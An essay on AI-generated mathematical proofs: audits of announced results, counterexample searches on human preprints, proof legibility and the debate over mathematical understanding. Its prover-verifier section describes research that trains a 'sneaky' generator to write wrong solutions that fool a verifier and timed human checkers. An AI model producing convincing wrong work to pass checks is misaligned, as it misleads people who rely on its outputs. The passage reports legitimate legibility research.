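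The model's claimed success rate on about 4,000 problems was about 9%, but that doesn't show what share of the proofs it presented as correct were wrong. On the other 3,600 or so, it may have reported failure, or it may have written wrong proofs that a later check caught. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell which happened more often. Jenne and colleagues avoided part of this problem by drawing their conjectures at random before running any model on them.

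### Omissions and errors in the August proofs

Mathematicians have had longer to examine the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, all of which came with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of individual chapters and found no confirmed, substantive error in any main result. The audit did not reconstruct the proofs, and the assessments came from the Sienickis' own review project. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each.

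Their audit uses four categories for what a reviewer might report:

- **Confirmed error:** a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated condition or a counterexample.
- **Unresolved gap:** a necessary step without enough justification for anyone else to verify it.
- **Omission in the writing:** a missing derivation that a reader can supply without changing the claim.
- **Incomplete verification:** the reviewer did not check deeply enough to reach a verdict.

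A proof that a function is bounded on (0,1) might cite its continuity on [0,1] without naming the extreme value theorem. A reader can easily supply the theorem, so this is only an omission. Applying the theorem directly to (0,1) is an error. Bounding the function on each interval from 1/n to 1 − 1/n and claiming that a single bound follows "by standard arguments" leaves a gap. Some special property of the function might justify the step, but the reader can't tell.

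In the August proofs, the clearest omission was in Chapter 10, which describes an optimisation as "direct" without showing the steps. Chapter 8, on a conjecture about the volume of convex bodies, was harder to classify. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, while another asked for major ones because several passages of analysis were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore class the verification as incomplete and decline to call the result either refuted or fully verified. The Lean proof doesn't resolve the doubts, which are about the written argument.

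The most instructive case was an error that did not exist. An early audit of Chapter 6, on quantum games, objected that a lemma had a condition the wrong way round. The manuscript's condition was that the average probability of failure exceeds a number δ:

(1/(n − |D|)) Σ_{i∉D} P(W̄_i | W_D) > δ

The bar over W_i means that the event W_i does not happen. The software that extracted the PDF's text had dropped the bar, which turned the probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after seeing the typeset page. A model that reads extracted text could make the same mistake, and asking it to check again would not help unless it also saw the original page.

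Later research has given some of the results independent support. OpenAI had shown that a standard problem, finding the nearest point of a lattice, is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). A later paper by Song improved this to nearly n^(1/8). If Song's proof is correct and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker result must also be true, even if its written proof has faults.

### Looking for errors in human papers

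Models can also check papers by human mathematicians. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, describes a study for MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from recent preprints and searched for an explicit counterexample to each. A further step verified each counterexample and classified how serious it was.

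This method avoids much of the difficulty of judging a proof. The model could offer 1/x as a counterexample to the false claim about continuous functions on (0,1), and anyone could check it within a minute. But the method can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample. A paper that used the extreme value theorem to show that x² is bounded on (0,1) would pass.

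*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) gives a real example of an error that this method would probably miss. Castillo-Ramirez asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a 2023 paper he had co-written. It found a mistake in the proof of one theorem but added that the theorem still seemed to be true. His co-author had noticed the same mistake months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers in all. It reported mistakes in five, all of them real, but he does not know how many it missed in the others.

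The MathArena study compared papers from before and after the start of August 2026:

| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
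| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The 1.5% figure represents only two papers. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, a sample of 137 would contain two or fewer such papers only about 1% of the time, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The rate of minor errors also fell, by almost half, and that figure is based on many more papers.

Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that authors had begun running their drafts through a model and fixing the errors it found. Many colleagues have told him they do this. If he is right, the newer papers contain fewer false theorems, at least of the kind a model can detect.

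He also suggests that part of the fall may be due to errors that are still in the papers but that the model missed. More than a quarter of the preprints from August and September acknowledged using AI, and errors in an argument written by a model may be harder for a model to detect. A change in the mix of subjects could also have contributed.

One could test this by planting similar false claims in human-written and AI-written papers and measuring how many of each the model finds. Comparing papers that disclose AI use with those that don't would not settle the question, because authors who write with AI are probably also more likely to check with it.

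## Are justified and sourced proofs easier for people to follow?

A proof can pass every check and its readers may still not understand why the theorem is true. Readers may want to confirm each step or to grasp the main idea, and they have limited time for either. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes a talk in which the mathematician Terence Tao divided work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion, the stage at which people come to understand a checked argument. Stating every reason makes verification easier but can make digestion harder.

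### Every reason, but no main idea

If you remove two diagonally opposite corner squares from an 8 × 8 chessboard, 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can't cover the other 62. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour.

Here is the same proof with the reasons written out:

1. Give the square in row i and column j the number i + j.
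2. The two squares under a domino have numbers that differ by 1, because they are neighbours in a row or column (step 1).
3. Each domino therefore covers one even square and one odd square (step 2).
4. Each row of the full board has four even and four odd squares, so the board has 32 of each (step 1).
5. The missing corners have the numbers 2 and 16, which are both even (step 1).
6. This leaves 30 even squares and 32 odd ones (steps 4 and 5).
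7. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 even squares and 31 odd ones (step 3).
8. The dominoes therefore can't cover the board (steps 6 and 7).

The long version is easier to check because each line lists its premises. But it doesn't explain why step 1 is there, and a reader can approve all eight lines without noticing that "even" and "odd" are the board's two colours. The short version skips the counting and gives the idea in one sentence. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Gowers, who wrote in 2000 that anyone trying to understand a result saves a lot of time by reducing it to two or three main ideas.

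Lamport's structured proofs offer a compromise, because a reader can read the top-level steps and expand only the doubtful ones. The writer still has to choose top-level steps that show the idea of the proof, and numbering the steps doesn't help the writer choose them.

### A small verifier and timed readers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested whether training can make solutions easier for people to check. Working at OpenAI, they used models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems with known answers. In their main runs, the verifier, which checked the solutions, had about a thousandth of the training compute of the generator, which wrote them.

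In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The generator then practised two roles, earning a reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly if they were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The next verifier trained partly on these solutions, so tricks that had worked tended to stop working. Over the rounds, the generator needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

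The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. They left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI also trained a comparison model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked the same problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. With the helpful generator, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics and solved far fewer problems.

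In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model wrote that Shawna is 3² = 9, which is the right number, but didn't explain it. After five rounds, the model restated each fact from the problem before using it, so a reader could see where every number came from.

The gain in readability came with lower accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the older study's model answered about 60% of problems correctly when trained with the game and 80% when trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes this as keeping half of the improvement that came from training only for correctness.

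The size of the verifier mattered too. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the generator, training became unstable and the generator stayed weak. A verifier of the same size as the generator led to accurate output that was hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, although they couldn't rule out that badly chosen settings were the cause. If the same holds for proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2's training would not have made its proofs easier to read, because its generator and verifier were the same size.

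This experiment measured how well people check a solution under time pressure. Nobody asked the contractors to explain a solution or use its method on another problem, so the results don't show much about whether they understood the main idea. A word problem that takes 45 seconds to check is also very different from a research proof.

The evidence on the sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. They caught fewer wrong solutions in later rounds, perhaps because the errors were subtler or because the contractors were tired. If the errors were subtler, the training that makes correct solutions easier to check also produces a model that writes more convincing wrong ones.

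### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could explain the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta. One copy learned to solve school problems. A second copy, the translator, learned to rewrite the solutions, without changing the final answer, so that a smaller verifier could check them.

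The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and its rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the older game reached 22.3%. This comparison may be unfair to the older method because its generator could not reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee name as a possible cause of the lower accuracy. They report that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but they did not test them on people.

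The method would need a different test of faithfulness for proofs. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. A proof of a given theorem always ends with that theorem, so a translator could replace a faulty argument with a different one and still pass. Barkallah and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each rewritten proof with the original.

### What a shorter formal proof leaves out

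Lean can guarantee that a rewritten proof is still valid, so researchers can let a model rearrange formal proofs freely. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters to rewrite research-level Lean proofs for three separate goals: using fewer commands, citing fewer library results by name, and dividing more of the argument into independent subproofs.

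In each round, the model writes several versions of every proof. Lean checks which versions are valid, and a program scores those. The model then trains on pairs of versions. Some pairs contain two improved proofs with different scores, and the rest pair an improved proof with one that is invalid or no real improvement. The model also receives extra context, including what remains to be proved after each command and a summary of the proof in ordinary language.

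The table shows the average change per proof on the test set, using the best of 16 attempts.

| Stage | Commands removed | Subproofs added | Named results removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.118 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| With extra context | 0.236 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Round 1 | 0.265 | 0.062 | 0.137 |
| Round 2 | 0.318 | 0.134 | 0.206 |
| Round 3 | 0.330 | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| Round 4 | 0.299 | 0.096 | not reported |

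All three scores peaked in the second or third round and then fell. Ahuja and colleagues think the model had learned the most common and useful rewrites by then.

At its best, the model removed only a third of a command per proof on average. It shortened about one proof in eight, by an average of roughly two and a half commands. In Mathlib, where proofs are often already concise, the average was 0.016 commands per proof. A much larger model, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, removed 0.660 commands per proof without the extra context and 0.875 with it.

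Using fewer commands can also remove information that helps a person follow a proof. One original proof handled the two directions of an "if and only if" statement separately. The shortened version uses Lean's automatic simplifier instead, so a reader no longer sees how either direction is proved. Removing named results has a similar drawback, because the automation may still use those results without listing them. A proof can therefore score better by showing less of its justification.

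Ahuja and colleagues describe their scores as proxies and did not ask the maintainers of Lean libraries which versions they prefer. Of the three goals, dividing a proof into subproofs seems the most likely to help human readers, but this is a guess without evidence from readers themselves.

### Ratings and reports from mathematicians

Human ratings of prose proofs rarely separate readability from correctness. The students who graded NaturalProver's proofs found more of them useful when the model had theorem titles to work from, but more of those proofs were also correct. First Proof's latest round scored exposition separately, but the systems it compared differed in many ways besides how they justified their steps. Experiments by Sun and by Barkallah and colleagues measured how well models find errors in restructured proofs, which doesn't show that people would find those proofs easier to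 read.

The evidence here includes no direct test of whether reasons and sources make research proofs easier to follow. Such a test would give one group of readers a proof with its reasons and sources, and a similar group the same proof without them. Researchers would time both groups, ask them to find planted errors, and then have them explain the main idea or adapt the argument to a new case. Without such a test, the best available guide is what mathematicians say about their own experience.

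Najib Idrissi, of Université Paris Cité, uses models to find references, explain unfamiliar mathematics and look for counterexamples. But Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, is much less impressed by their mathematical writing, in which elementary details take several paragraphs and the key point is easy to miss in a turn of phrase. QED's designers also complained about proofs that dwell on easy steps. Idrissi warns that polished writing can make a gap in a proof harder to notice.

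The same models explain well and write badly, plausibly because a person who asks for an explanation has already decided what matters, while the writer of a paper has to decide that for the reader. Asking a model to justify every step doesn't help it decide what matters and may make the problem worse.

### The dispute over understanding

How much it matters that people can follow a proof depends on what the proof is for. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read, criticise and generalise the proof and reuse its ideas. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply that argument to the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October. They maintain that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", even if Lean has verified it, because it conveys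 only a yes or a no.

Euler's formula is their most persuasive example. For a solid with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Euler had no precise definition of such a solid, and the formula fails for some shapes that seem to qualify. V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century and developed better definitions as a result. They would have had less reason to argue if they had been given a certificate that the formula holds for one fixed definition.

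Other parts of their case are much weaker. DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, but Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same month as their paper. They also say that a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. Yet many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof removes that assumption whether or not anyone has read it. They answer this kind of objection by saying that nobody systematically goes through the literature deleting such conditions. That may be true, but a mathematician who needs one of those theorems can now use it unconditionally.

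Idrissi's position is easier to defend. He thinks that knowing a statement is true is valuable, sometimes enormously, even when the proof gives little insight. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but he would consider the work unfinished until he understood why the answer was true.

A declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, makes a more moderate case than DeMillo and Lipton's. Tao, a signatory, posted it in September 2026 (Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until, ideally, students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists object that AI companies often rush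 to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited earlier work. They also say that AI could speed up genuine understanding.

More than 7,200 people signed the Fields medallists' letter within five days. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, did not sign it and published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026).

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a criticism from Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He argues that if counting theorems is a poor measure of mathematical value, mathematicians should also change how they reward one another.

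### Can people digest a proof later?

The other response, by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, is that people can interpret proofs after a machine has produced them. Mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

Some historical evidence supports this reply, including an example that DeMillo and Lipton use themselves. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after the first proofs. DeMillo and Lipton cite it to show that mathematicians honour illuminating second proofs. The example also shows that mathematicians can find a second proof long after they know the theorem is true.

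Experts can respond much faster when a result is famous. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) cites a paper dated 20 May in which Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin comment on the disproof. Their commentary is good evidence that the result got expert attention, but it doesn't show how many other people can now follow the argument.

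Chi, Liu and Nie likewise rewrote the AI-found proof about the Manin constant before presenting it. But in both cases the problem was well known and specialists wanted to work on the proof. Shortening a proof also isn't enough to make it readable. The Riemann hypothesis proof had a much shorter Lean version while a readable account was still unfinished.

Large releases are harder for people to follow. If one specialist needed a month to understand and explain each result, the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would take 31 years of work. Many of them are far less famous than the unit distance conjecture. Idrissi says that people won't do this work just because the results exist, and that they need time and recognition for it.

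Trombetti (2026) argues in *ProofForum* that someone who turns fifty machine-written pages into five clear ones has made a real intellectual contribution. He calls this work "humanization" and wants mathematicians to get credit for it. On his website, ProofForum, he invites people to find gaps in AI-generated proofs, simplify the proofs and explain their central ideas. He has posted some of these proofs himself without checking every detail, hoping that someone who cares about the problems will read them.

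Credit might not be enough if a machine solution makes people lose interest in the problem. DeMillo and Lipton report Tao's warning that undigested solutions discourage mathematicians from exploring other, more insightful approaches. Nguyen instead expects a supply of machine proofs to force people to decide what is worth understanding. To find out who is right, researchers could follow a random sample of machine-proved theorems for several years and count how many acquire an explanation that other mathematicians use.
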